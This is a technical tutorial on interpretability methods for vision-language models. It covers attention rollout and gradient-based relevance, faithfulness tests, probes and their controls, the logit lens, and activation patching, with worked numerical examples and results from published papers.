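|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, answer token | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Layer 1, word | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Layer 1, object | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Layer 2, answer token | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

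After averaging with the identity, the answer token's row in layer 2 becomes $(0.6, 0.35, 0.05)$. Multiplying it by the averaged matrix for layer 1 gives

$$(0.6,\ 0.35,\ 0.05)\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.15&0.05\\0.05&0.55&0.4\\0.05&0.05&0.9\end{pmatrix}=(0.5,\ 0.285,\ 0.215).$$

The object's score is 0.215, compared with 0.1 in the last layer's map. Of the 0.215, $0.35\times0.4=0.14$ comes through the word, a route that the last layer's map doesn't show.

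Rollout still uses only the attention weights, so the object would keep its 0.215 even if the word's value vector were zero. The scores are also the same whether the answer being explained is "Yes" or "No". In most VLMs, a causal mask lets the first token attend only to itself, so any weight that rollout traces back to that token stays there through all the earlier layers. In a deep model, much of the score can collect at the start of the sequence, regardless of what is there.

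### Weighting attention by gradients

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, bring in the answer. For a chosen logit $y$, they compute how much it would change with each attention weight, multiply by the weight, drop negative results and average over heads:

$$\bar A=\text{mean}_h\big[(\nabla A\odot A)^+\big],\qquad \nabla A=\frac{\partial y}{\partial A}.$$

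In the example above, suppose that more attention to the word in layer 2 would lower the logit of "No" (gradient −1), while more attention to the object would raise it (gradient 2). The word's entry becomes 0 and the object's becomes $2\times0.1=0.2$. The gradient reflects the value vectors and how the later layers use them. The rescaling of queries and keys described in the first section does not change it.

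A one-stream model needs only one relevance matrix $R$, which starts as the identity. Each layer updates it by $R\leftarrow R+\bar A R$. A two-stream model such as LXMERT needs four matrices. With $t$ for text and $i$ for image, $R^{ti}$ holds the relevance of each object to each text token. $R^{tt}$ and $R^{ii}$ start as identities, and $R^{ti}$ and $R^{it}$ start at zero. Self-attention among the words mixes whatever the words already contain, so

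$$R^{tt}\leftarrow R^{tt}+\bar A R^{tt},\qquad R^{ti}\leftarrow R^{ti}+\bar A R^{ti}.$$

When words draw on objects through cross-attention, the updates are

$$R^{ti}\leftarrow R^{ti}+(\bar R^{tt})^\top\bar A\,\bar R^{ii},\qquad R^{tt}\leftarrow R^{tt}+\bar A R^{it}.$$

The bar on $R$ means subtracting the identity, scaling each row to sum to 1, and adding the identity back. Without this normalisation, the small gradients would make mixing count for very little. The rules for the image side are the same, with $t$ and $i$ swapped. At the end, the special token's row in $R^{ti}$ gives the scores for the objects, and its row in $R^{tt}$ gives the scores for the words.

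### Deletion and insertion tests

Nobody knows the true importance of each token, so researchers test the scores by removing or restoring tokens in order of score. A deletion test removes tokens from the highest score to the lowest and records accuracy, or the probability of the original answer, after each step. If the ranking is good, these values fall quickly, so a smaller area under their curve is better. An insertion test starts from an empty input and restores tokens in the same order, and a larger area is better. Chefer and colleagues also removed tokens from the lowest score to the highest, in which case accuracy should fall slowly if the ranking is good.

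They ran both orders on 10,000 VQA questions. These are the areas for LXMERT:

| Method | Objects, highest first (lower is better) | Objects, lowest first (higher is better) | Words, highest first (lower is better) | Words, lowest first (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted relevance | 51.1 | 63.2 | 21.6 | 48.7 |
| Raw attention | 54.2 | 61.3 | 32.6 | 38.3 |
| Rollout, adapted to cross-attention | 57.2 | 58.6 | 39.3 | 32.1 |

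Relevance clearly outperforms raw attention for words, but by only two or three points for objects. The object curves leave less room for differences because LXMERT still answers around 40% of the questions with no objects. Rollout does badly for both. For objects, the area under the curve is nearly the same whether the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked ones are removed first, as it would be with a random ranking. For words, removing the ones rollout ranked lowest hurt performance more than removing the ones it ranked highest.

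The main weakness of these tests is that a photo with half its patches blanked out is unlike anything in the training data, so the answer may change because the input is strange, even if the missing patches contained no evidence. In one example from *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (2024), by Wu, Kang and colleagues, removing the top-scoring 30% of pixels lowered a vision transformer's confidence by more than 0.9, both with two published scoring methods and with random scores. On standard deletion measures across three datasets, random scores sometimes beat published methods. Rankings also depended on the removal order. The integrated gradients method ranked best on three measures that remove the highest-scoring pixels first, but worst on one that removes the lowest-scoring pixels first.

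### Whether the scores have the right size and sign

Wu and colleagues propose a different test, SaCo, which removes only a small part of the image at a time. It sorts the pixels by score into ten equal groups, replaces one group at a time with the image's mean colour, and records the drop in confidence. It then compares every pair of groups. If the group with the higher total score caused at least as large a drop as the other, the difference between their scores counts as positive, and otherwise as negative. The result is the sum of these signed differences divided by the sum of their absolute values.

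For example, three groups might have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and cause drops of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. The first group has the highest score and causes the largest drop, so we add the differences between its score and the other two, 0.3 and 0.5. The second group has a higher score than the third but causes a smaller drop, so we subtract their difference, 0.2. Dividing the total by the sum of the three differences gives $0.6/1.0=0.6$. A perfect ordering gives 1, and random scores give 0 on average.

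On ImageNet, averaged over three vision transformers, raw attention had a SaCo score of 0.18 and rollout 0.25. Using gradients in the last layer alone gave 0.38, and Chefer and colleagues' method, which uses gradients in all layers, gave 0.46. Gradients therefore helped more than combining layers did. But the scores depend on the number of groups. Chefer and colleagues' method scored 0.60 with five groups and 0.37 with twenty. With twenty, its score was almost the same as that of a rival it had easily beaten before. SaCo can also underestimate a patch's importance if the rest of the image contains the same evidence.

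*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduces the faithfulness violation test, which checks only the sign of a token's score. The test removes the token with the largest absolute score. If that score is positive, confidence in the answer should fall. If confidence rises instead, the score has the wrong sign, because the token was evidence against the answer. Liu and colleagues average over three ways of removing a token (cutting it out, blocking attention to it, or replacing it with a blank) so that the result depends less on any one method.

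On VQAv2, raw attention failed in 40% of cases and attention multiplied by its gradient failed in 6%. Raw attention can't do well here because its weights are never negative, so they can't mark a token as evidence against the prediction. Using only the sign of the gradient lowered the failure rate to 27%, and using only its size lowered the rate to 25%, so both contribute. Gradient methods failed more often on transformers than on simpler attention models, and failures generally became more common as Liu and colleagues added layers to text models.

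### Attention that resembles human attention

Another way to judge a map is to compare it with where people look. Sikarwar and Kreiman (2022) did this for ViLBERT in *On the Efficacy of Co-Attention Transformer Layers in Visual Question Answering*. They used 1,374 questions for which people had clicked on a blurred photo to sharpen the parts they needed. The rank correlation between ViLBERT's cross-attention and the human maps was 0.434, well above the 0.25 or so of older networks but below the 0.618 between one person and another.

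They then shuffled the words, turning "What color is the floor?" into "Is color floor what the?" The maps' similarity to human attention hardly changed, but accuracy fell from 76.6% to 60.2%. Removing nouns affected the maps most. ViLBERT's attention therefore seems to follow keywords, while its answers depend partly on word order, which has little effect on these maps. The maps are averages over all heads and words, so single heads may have changed more. Even so, the experiment illustrates that similarity to human attention makes a map plausible but is little evidence that it is faithful.

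### Sinks and registers

Attention weights must sum to 1, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no token is relevant. Trained transformers often put it on a few tokens that the answer doesn't need, known as attention sinks. The bare wall in the first example acts as a sink, getting most of the weight but contributing almost nothing. According to *AnswerMap* (2026), which cites work by Kang and colleagues on sinks in VLMs, sinks are why attention maps in Qwen3-VL barely change when the question is about a different object.

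Darcet and colleagues reported in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) that a small share of patches in vision transformers, mostly in plain background, end up with embeddings about ten times as long as the others. Simple classifiers trained on these embeddings were worse at recovering the patch's position and pixels, but better at naming the main object in the photo. The model seems to use patches with little content of their own to store information about the whole image. Adding registers, a few trained tokens that stand for no part of the image, removed the long embeddings from the background and made the attention maps cleaner.

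When a heat map highlights part of the sky in a model without registers, the model may be using information from that spot, but the information need not be about the sky.

### Sharp attention and correct answers

Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, found almost no correlation between how focused a model's attention was and whether its answer was correct, although people often trust an answer more if the attention map has one clear focus. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. They averaged each layer's attention to the image over heads and answer tokens, then measured how spread out it was (its entropy) and how many separate clusters it formed. Over 3,090 cases, the correlation with correctness was 0.001 for the number of clusters (95% confidence interval −0.034 to 0.036) and −0.012 for entropy.

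Part of the reason is that different questions call for different patterns of attention. In about 15% of a sample of LLaVA's failures, attention was focused on the right object. In about 22% of its correct cases, attention was scattered, mostly for questions about the whole scene, such as whether it is raining. Both kinds of case weaken the correlation between focused attention and correct answers.

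Neither measure depends on *where* the attention falls, so the result counts against sharpness, not against attention to the right place. But attention to the right place isn't enough for a correct answer either. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) describes cases in which attention covers the right region but the text gives it the wrong attribute.

Mann and colleagues also tried to predict correctness with trained classifiers. The table uses POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a named object is in the image. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

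| Predictor of correctness | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread and clusters of attention | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Model's confidence in its answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Probe on an embedding from the best layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. A larger network trained on LLaVA's full attention maps from all 32 layers reached 0.725, so the maps contain some information about correctness, though not in their sharpness. The probe's advantage is smaller elsewhere. Across four benchmarks, it beat the model's own confidence in 7 of 12 comparisons, and for PaliGemma on VQAv2 it scored 0.795 while confidence scored 0.892. The paper also reports that a linear probe on LLaVA's final layer scored only 0.620 on POPE, so the result depends heavily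 on the probe's design.

Attention still matters to the computation. Masking the 30% of patches with the most attention lowered LLaVA's accuracy by 8.2 points and PaliGemma's by 11.3. Mann and colleagues don't report the drop from masking a random 30%, so some of the loss may come simply from removing that much of the image. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) includes that control for another model. Masking random regions caused a drop of 6.1 points, while masking the same number of the most attended regions caused a drop of 47.3. In that model, which has a component trained to find relevant regions, attention clearly identifies the regions the answer depends on.

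Mann and colleagues also looked for the source of the reliability signal. Feed-forward networks, which attention maps leave out, accounted for 48% to 82% of the change in the embedding at the layer where image information most affects the answer. In LLaVA, disabling the five coordinates that a probe relied on most lowered accuracy by 2 points, a difference of only four answers out of 200, while disabling five random ones had no effect. Disabling about half the coordinates in one layer lowered PaliGemma's accuracy by 1 point and did not lower Qwen2-VL's.

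### Asking about one strip at a time

*AnswerMap* scores each part of a photo using only the model's outputs. It cuts the photo into eight horizontal and eight vertical strips, shows the model each strip alone, and asks whether it contains what the question is about. The score of a cell is the probability of "yes" for its row times the probability of "yes" for its column. If the bottom strip gets 0.9 and the left strip 0.8, the bottom left cell scores 0.72. An 8 × 8 map takes 16 queries, compared with 65 for occlusion, which greys out one cell at a time and measures how the answer changes.

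The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-4B. The first test has the model point at an object and measures how often the map ranks that cell above a random one. The second blanks out the eight highest-ranked cells, an eighth of the photo, and counts how many correct answers change.

| Method | Agreement with the model's pointing | Answers changed, TextVQA (%) | Answers changed, GQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
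| AnswerMap | 0.824 | 53.4 | 22.4 |
| Occlusion | 0.649 | 48.8 | 18.2 |
| Gradient-weighted relevance | 0.656 | 36.8 | 17.1 |
| Attention, best layer | 0.380 | 18.8 | 3.0 |
| Rollout | 0.457 | 9.5 | 3.4 |
| Random | 0.486 | 8.2 | 4.5 |

Blurring the cells instead of greying them out gave almost the same numbers on TextVQA, a benchmark of questions about text in photos, which makes it less likely that the grey squares caused the results. On three larger models, AnswerMap's lead over occlusion in the TextVQA deletion test shrank to less than one point, so its main advantage there is that it needs less computation. It also runs on closed models that return answer probabilities, and the paper demonstrates this on OpenAI's GPT-6-sol.

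However, the map shows what the model finds in isolated strips, which is a different computation from answering the question about the whole photo. A strip containing a knife can score highly even if the model used a shortcut to reach its original answer. If a photo contains two matching objects, the map also highlights the two empty cells where one object's row crosses the other's column.

### Tracing evidence through written reasoning

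Many VLMs now write out their reasoning before they answer, so image information can reach the answer through the generated words. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents VTRACE, which follows these routes. For each pair of tokens, VTRACE calculates how much the earlier token contributed to the later one's update, using the values as well as the attention weights. It first subtracts the average value of all image tokens or all text tokens, to isolate what is particular to each token, and keeps only contributions that point in the same direction as the update.

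The results form a matrix $W$, scaled so that its largest entry is about 1. VTRACE then adds up the routes of every length,

$$R=\gamma W+\gamma^2W^2+\gamma^3W^3+\dots=(I-\gamma W)^{-1}-I,$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much longer routes count. The sum is finite because tokens contribute only to later ones. If a patch contributes 0.1 to the answer directly, 0.5 to the word "badge" in the reasoning, and that word contributes 0.6 to the answer, then with $\gamma=1$ the patch's total is $0.1+0.5\times0.6=0.4$. In one of the paper's examples, an officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 patches by direct contribution and 2nd when all routes counted.

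In its last step, VTRACE makes image and text scores comparable. It masks all image tokens alone, all text tokens alone, and both together, then uses the resulting drops in the response's likelihood to set the total score for each kind of token.

Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven other methods on six visual reasoning benchmarks, using Qwen3-VL-8B. When they ranked only image tokens, VTRACE averaged 0.64 on insertion and 0.34 on deletion, against 0.58 and 0.41 for rollout. When they ranked image and text tokens together, it improved on the strongest competitor by 7.1% on insertion and 18.0% on deletion. Leaving out the indirect routes lowered its joint insertion score from 0.610 to 0.470, a larger drop than from removing any other part of the method.

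These are still insertion and deletion tests, and the published comparison includes no random ranking to show how much of a score comes from damaging the input. They also measure the likelihood of the whole written response, and the model predicts each word from the earlier words as well as the masked image. If a badge already appears in the reasoning, the model can predict much of what follows without the patch that shows the badge.

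## Reading information out of the embeddings

A relevance score can show that the patch with the knife mattered to an answer, but not whether the embedding there contained the knife's height, its colour or something else. To find out, researchers use probes to try to predict such properties from the embeddings. The probe that estimated whether LLaVA's answers were correct is one example, but most probes predict simpler properties, such as an object's position or colour.

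### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier with a single layer. To build one for height, a researcher runs the model on a few thousand photos of knives, saves one embedding $h$ per photo from a chosen layer, and labels each photo by whether the knife is in the top half. The model's own weights stay fixed. Training adjusts only the vector $w$ and the number $b$ in

$$p(\text{top})=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

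and the researcher then measures accuracy on new photos.

In the first section's example, the second number in $(0.67, 0.29)$ is the height of a low knife. Rotating the axes turned this vector into $(0.72, -0.08)$. A probe can still recover the height because training can pick out any direction. With $w=(0.5, 0.87)$, the rotated vector gives $0.5\times0.72-0.87\times0.08\approx0.29$, and $b=-0.5$ then separates low knives from high ones.

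The probe's accuracy needs a baseline for comparison. If 80% of the knives are in the bottom half, a probe that always predicts "bottom" scores 80%. A score well above the baseline means a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates separates the two classes at that layer. A low score is harder to interpret, since the information may be in a form that no weighted sum can extract, or in another token's embedding.

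### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

The raw pixels also contain the knife's height, and a large enough network could learn to extract it. A powerful probe can therefore succeed even if the model itself has not extracted the height. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to check for this.

Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict parts of speech, with 45 possible tags, from the embeddings of ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks. They also created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag and keeping it the same wherever the word appeared, so that "knife" might always count as an adverb. A probe can get these tags right only by memorising which word has which tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

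| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real tags. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units can learn arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Real-tag accuracy was slightly higher in ELMo's first layer than in its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher in the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer may be more accurate only because individual words are easier to identify from it.

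One objection is that the control task is too unlike the real one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, whereas the word's control tag never changes, so the best model for the control task is one that simply memorises each word's tag. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces the control with a measure of how compactly the labels can be encoded given the embeddings. A probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule then scores worse, even if it is just as accurate.

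Image tokens have no fixed vocabulary, so vision researchers often shuffle the labels instead. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) retrained each probe 1,000 times on shuffled answers and marked its real score as notable only if it exceeded 95% of the scores from shuffled answers. This tests whether a score is better than luck but not whether the probe memorised something, because shuffled answers contain no consistent rule to memorise. A closer counterpart to Hewitt and Liang's control would give all knives one random label, all plates another, and so on.

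### Image tokens as words

The logit lens needs no trained probe. A language model computes its output by multiplying the last layer's embedding by a matrix $W_U$, which has one row per vocabulary item. The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same matrix to the embedding of token $i$ at an earlier layer $\ell$,

$$\text{logits}=W_U\,h_i^{(\ell)},$$

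and lists the words with the highest logits. Since it trains nothing, it can't learn the task itself. The price is that it finds only information that lies along the directions the model uses for output words.

In *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024) found that in the later layers of LLaVA-1.5, many image tokens decode to words for what their patch shows. A patterned sweater, for example, produced "swe" and "diam", presumably for "diamond". There was little reason to expect this, because LLaVA is not trained to predict words at image token positions.

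They measured how common this is using 170 photos, each with one large object. In the best layer for each photo, the top word named the object at 23.7% of its patches on average. The average for Qwen2-VL-2B was 6.5%. Picking the best layer for each photo raises these numbers, but requiring the object's own name lowers them, because "diam" on a sweater would count as a miss.

Two methods extract more information from the same tokens. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) reports that the plain logit lens often returns commas, "a" or "in" for image patches. After the researchers removed a component shared by text embeddings, the same patches decoded to words such as "bench" and "refrigerator". *LatentLens* (2026) compares each image token with embeddings that the language model computes for words in real sentences, and describes the token by its nearest neighbours. With this method, GPT-5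 judged 72.3% of image tokens interpretable, averaged over all layers. Interpretability is a looser standard than naming the object, so this figure isn't directly comparable to Neo and colleagues' 23.7%.

LatentLens also tests a model trained only to answer "Where is [object]?" with "top" or "bottom", and concludes that image tokens become readable in this way only if training includes a language task such as captioning. So if a lens returns nonsense for a model trained only on the knife question, the height may still be present in the embeddings.

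### Removing the object's tokens

Neo and colleagues also tested where LLaVA's information about an object is located. They replaced selected image tokens with an average image token at the input to the language model, then checked whether the model could still identify the object. Each object covered only about 2–4% of the photo. They kept only photos in which LLaVA recognised the object normally but failed when noise covered it, which excludes objects the model can guess from the surroundings.

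The table shows the percentage of originally correct answers that became wrong. The model either described the photo, answered "Is there a [object] in this image?", or answered a specific question such as "What is on the bed?"

| Replaced tokens | Average number | Description | Yes/no | Specific question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 12.6 | 33.3 | 15.4 | 33.3 |
| Object and adjacent tokens | 33.4 | 71.8 | 51.3 | 86.7 |
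| Highest scores by integrated gradients | 40 | 48.7 | 35.9 | 50.0 |
| Unusually long embeddings (registers) | 3.1 | 5.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 |
| Random | 40 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random | 250 | 24.4 | 0.0 | 16.7 |

Much of the information about an object is near its position, but some of it lies outside the object's own patches. Replacing only the object's patches changed at most a third of the descriptions or answers, and also replacing one ring of neighbouring patches more than doubled the effect. The image encoder has evidently mixed information between nearby patches before the language model starts. The background tokens with very long embeddings, which store information about the whole image, hardly mattered for this task.

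The percentages for descriptions and yes/no questions are all multiples of 1/39 or 1/41, so they seem to come from only about 40 photos, although 4,318 passed the filters. The gap between 71.8% and 2.4% is too wide for the small sample to matter much, and LLaVA-Phi, a related model, showed even larger effects. A solid block of the same size elsewhere in the photo would have been a better control than scattered random tokens.

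Another experiment blocked attention from the object and its neighbours to the last token, where the model computes its answer. With the block in layers 15–24, 82% of the correct answers stayed correct, compared with 99–100% for the earliest layers. Even with the block in every layer, 67% stayed correct. The last token must often get the information indirectly, for instance through the words of the question.

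### Which patches belong together

A patch-based model receives no list of objects, so it has to infer which patches belong to the same object, such as a knife. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) looked for this grouping with a probe that takes the embeddings $x$ and $y$ of two patches and predicts whether the patches show the same object.

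A linear probe on the pair can't do this well. Suppose one number in the embedding is $1$ for patches of the knife and $-1$ for patches of the plate. Two patches of the same object then add up to $2$ or $-2$, and patches of different objects add up to $0$, so no single threshold on the sum separates the cases. Their product does, since it is $1$ for the same object and $-1$ for different ones. Li and colleagues therefore used a quadratic probe,

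$$p(\text{same})=\sigma(x^\top W_1^\top W_2\,y+b),$$

which compares two projections of the embeddings by a dot product, much as attention compares queries and keys.

On DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer trained without labels, the probe was right for 90.2% of pairs, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". At the best layer, its accuracy was 84.2% in a transformer trained on ImageNet labels and 82.9% in CLIP, but only 76.3% in MAE, which learns by reconstructing hidden patches. All of these models are vision transformers, so their training probably explains the difference. Li and colleagues report that removing the signal from the activations hurt performance on later tasks, which is evidence that the model uses it.

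"Always different" is a weak baseline, however. Neighbouring patches usually belong to the same object, so a probe could beat it by reading only how far apart two patches are. A follow-up, *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026), found that the chance that the probe groups two patches of one object falls roughly exponentially with the distance between them, down to a floor above zero, and that the range doesn't depend on the object's size. A weaker part of the signal doesn't fade with distance but tracks the kind of object, so the probe confuses two knives more readily than a knife and a plate. The signal behind the 90.2% thus combines local coherence with object category, and is less like a list of separate objects than it first appears.

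Some questions require a model to compare objects after it has represented them. *Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori et al., 2024) studied vision transformers fine-tuned to judge whether two objects are the same or different. It often found a perceptual stage, in which the model extracts each object's features, such as shape and colour, followed by a relational stage, in which it compares the objects. A probe for "same" may therefore fail in a layer where probes for shape and colour already succeed.

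### Probing for mirages

Probes can also target how a model reached its answer. Models often describe images that nobody gave them, and *Mirage Probes* looks for signs of the same behaviour when the image is present. This can't be observed directly, so the researchers ran each question with and without the image and compared the two responses to label the one given with the image. That response counted as mirage-like if both runs gave the same answer in similar words, and as non-mirage if the model said it couldn't answer when the image was missing.

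Some topics and phrasings produce mirages more often, so a probe could predict these labels by detecting the topic. To limit this, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times without changing its meaning. When one version led to a mirage-like response and another did not, they kept the two responses as a pair, with the same image and nearly the same question. They also trained a text-only baseline, a Naive Bayes classifier that predicts the label from words.

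The table gives accuracies for linear probes on the embeddings and for the baseline. Ovis is Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen is a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Model | Probe, pairs (%) | Text only, pairs (%) | Probe, all examples (%) | Text only, all examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | Ovis | 75.0 | 61.9 | 68.1 | 75.4 |
| | Qwen | 72.0 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 77.1 |
| MMMU-Pro | Ovis | 65.0 | 57.7 | 73.1 | 81.1 |
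| | Qwen | 57.8 | 54.8 | 65.1 | 81.5 |
| MedXpertQA | Ovis | 68.0 | 66.7 | 57.1 | 67.5 |
| | Qwen | 57.2 | 45.5 | 63.2 | 79.6 |

Without pairing, the text-only classifier beat the probe every time, so those probe scores are not evidence of anything beyond wording. With pairing, the probe beat the classifier, clearly on VQA-RAD but by as little as 1.3 points elsewhere. The published probe scores use whichever way of averaging over tokens worked best, which could account for a margin that small.

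A second kind of probe used the difference between the activations with and without the image, and reached 97.4% for Ovis on VQA-RAD. The labels come from comparing the same two conditions, so this result is less impressive than it looks. The researchers also found no signal in the image encoder. For the pairs, a signal was very unlikely because both members have the same image and the encoder doesn't receive the question.

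They propose two kinds of mirage: textual bias, where the model answers from the question's wording and ignores visual information, and spurious images, where it builds a false visual representation and answers from that. To separate the two, they measured how much the question alone raises the log-probability of the right answer, compared with an uninformative prompt such as "What is the answer?" For Ovis, the average change was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. Mirages still occur on VQA-RAD, where wording alone doesn't help, and probes detect them best there, which fits the idea of spurious images.

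The evidence also fits other explanations. VQA-RAD covers only radiology, so its mirages may be easier to detect because they resemble one another. The researchers call their account a hypothesis and their evidence correlational. If the hypothesis is right, removing shortcuts from the question text would prevent only the first kind of mirage.

### Information that the answer doesn't use

Suppose a model computes the logits of "Yes" and "No" from the first coordinate of $(0.67, 0.29)$ alone. A probe on the second coordinate would recover the knife's height perfectly, but the height would have no effect on the answer. Neo and colleagues found a real case of this. In a photo of apples, the logit lens showed numbers at some background tokens, as if the model had counted, but replacing those tokens didn't change the model's description.

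In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between the information available in image embeddings and the information a model uses. They connected four frozen image encoders to the language model Vicuna and compared answers read directly from each encoder's embeddings with the full model's answers. In the matching tasks, one photo has a marked point and a second photo has four candidate points, labelled A to D. To get the encoder's answer, the researchers picked the candidate whose patch embedding was most similar to that of the marked point. This method involves no training, so the result can't be due to a probe learning the task. Only the depth task, which asks which of two objects is closer, needed a trained readout.

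These are the accuracies with DINOv2 as the encoder. In the last column, the full model received a blank image.

| Task | Encoder readout (%) | Full model (%) | Full model, blank image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the same point after a change of light or viewpoint | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Match corresponding parts of similar objects | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Match parts with the same function | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
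| Depth | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Art style | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Find the image with a different 3D object | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

On the first two tasks, the full model did worse with the photos than without them. CLIP and the other two encoders also lost accuracy on every task. The same readouts still worked on the image tokens through most of the language model's layers, so the information was still present there. Training up to ten extra prompt vectors helped little. For most tasks, fine-tuning the language model raised accuracy more than fine-tuning the encoder or the connecting network, so Fu and colleagues place the bottleneck in the language model.

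The comparison slightly favors the readout in the matching tasks, because it starts with the positions of the marked points and a rule for comparing them. The full model has to find the points, connect them with their letters and work out what to compare. The models are also old. But *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about judging the slant of textured surfaces. Its probes recovered the geometry from the image encoders of four VLMs, which suggests that the failures arise where the models connect vision to language.

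*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura et al., 2026) measures how many of a model's errors occur even though the model encodes the information needed to answer correctly. It tests LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions such as "What is the color of the traffic light?" One probe applies the logit lens to the image tokens inside the object's box and computes the share of competing colours that rank below the right one. If the right answer is "red" and it ranks above nine of ten competing colours, the score is 0.9. A linear classifier combines the scores from all layers. A second probe checks whether the model has located the object. Both probes were positive for 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

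Some of these detections could be false, so they also derived a lower bound. Let $\mu$ be the true share of errors with the evidence encoded, $m$ the share in which the probe detects nothing, and $m_0$ the share in which it would detect nothing if the evidence were really absent. Errors without evidence contribute $(1-\mu)\,m_0$ to $m$, so $m\ge(1-\mu)\,m_0$ and

$$\mu\ \ge\ 1-\frac{m}{m_0}.$$

The probe's failure rate on photos with noise added to the object stands in for $m_0$, which nobody can measure. This gives lower bounds of 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. The bounds hold only if the probe misses truly absent evidence at least as often as it misses noisy evidence, which is plausible but unproven. The questions cover only colour, material and shape.

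Veikherman and colleagues then increased the attention from the text to the object's region. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probe had found the evidence and 12% of the errors in which it had not. The difference suggests that the probe identifies information the model could have used, though the corrections in the second group suggest that it also misses some, as any probe may.

A successful probe with suitable controls therefore shows that the probe can extract the information at a particular point in the model, but not that the later layers extract it too. For the knife question, showing that would require changing the encoded height and checking whether the answer changes accordingly, as activation patching does.

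## Changing activations to find what causes an answer

Researchers test whether an answer depends on something a probe has found, such as the knife's height, by changing activations while the model runs and checking whether the answer changes.

### Ablation, knockout and patching

In an ablation, researchers replace the output of one component, such as an attention head, with an uninformative value, usually zero or the component's average output over many inputs. VisQA's pruning, which made a head's attention uniform, is a mild version. If some coordinate of a head's output is always between 4 and 6, setting it to 0 removes the information but also gives later layers a number that never occurred in training, and this alone may change the answer. Using the average lowers this risk.

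An attention knockout blocks the route between two sets of tokens by setting the scores between them to $-\infty$ before the softmax, as the causal mask does. In the example from the first section, the word "knife" gave weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to the knife, the plate and the window. If a researcher blocks the word's attention to the knife, the softmax divides all the weight between the plate (0.731) and the window (0.269), and the word receives $(0, 0.46)$ instead of $(0.67, 0.29)$. So the knockout removes the knife's height, but it also increases the contribution of the other two heights.

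Activation patching combines activations from two inputs, in three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model answers the question about the original photo, and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model gets a changed input that leads to a different answer.
3. In the patched run, the model gets the corrupted input again, but the researcher replaces one activation with its saved value from the clean run.

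With a score $s$ for each run, such as the logit of "No" minus the logit of "Yes", the normalised effect is

$$\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{corrupted}}}{s_{\text{clean}}-s_{\text{corrupted}}} .$$

Suppose the score is 4 when the knife is at the bottom of the photo, −2 when it is at the top, and 2.5 after the patch. The effect is $(2.5+2)/(4+2)=0.75$, so restoring this one activation recovers three quarters of the difference. An effect of 0 means the patch did not change the score. Values below 0 or above 1 are also possible.

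Researchers can also patch from the corrupted run into the clean one, and the result may differ from patching the other way. Suppose two heads pass on the knife's height and either is enough for the right answer. Restoring one of them in the corrupted run brings the answer back, so each head looks important, but corrupting one of them in the clean run changes nothing, so neither looks important. If the model needs both heads, the results reverse.

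### How to corrupt an image

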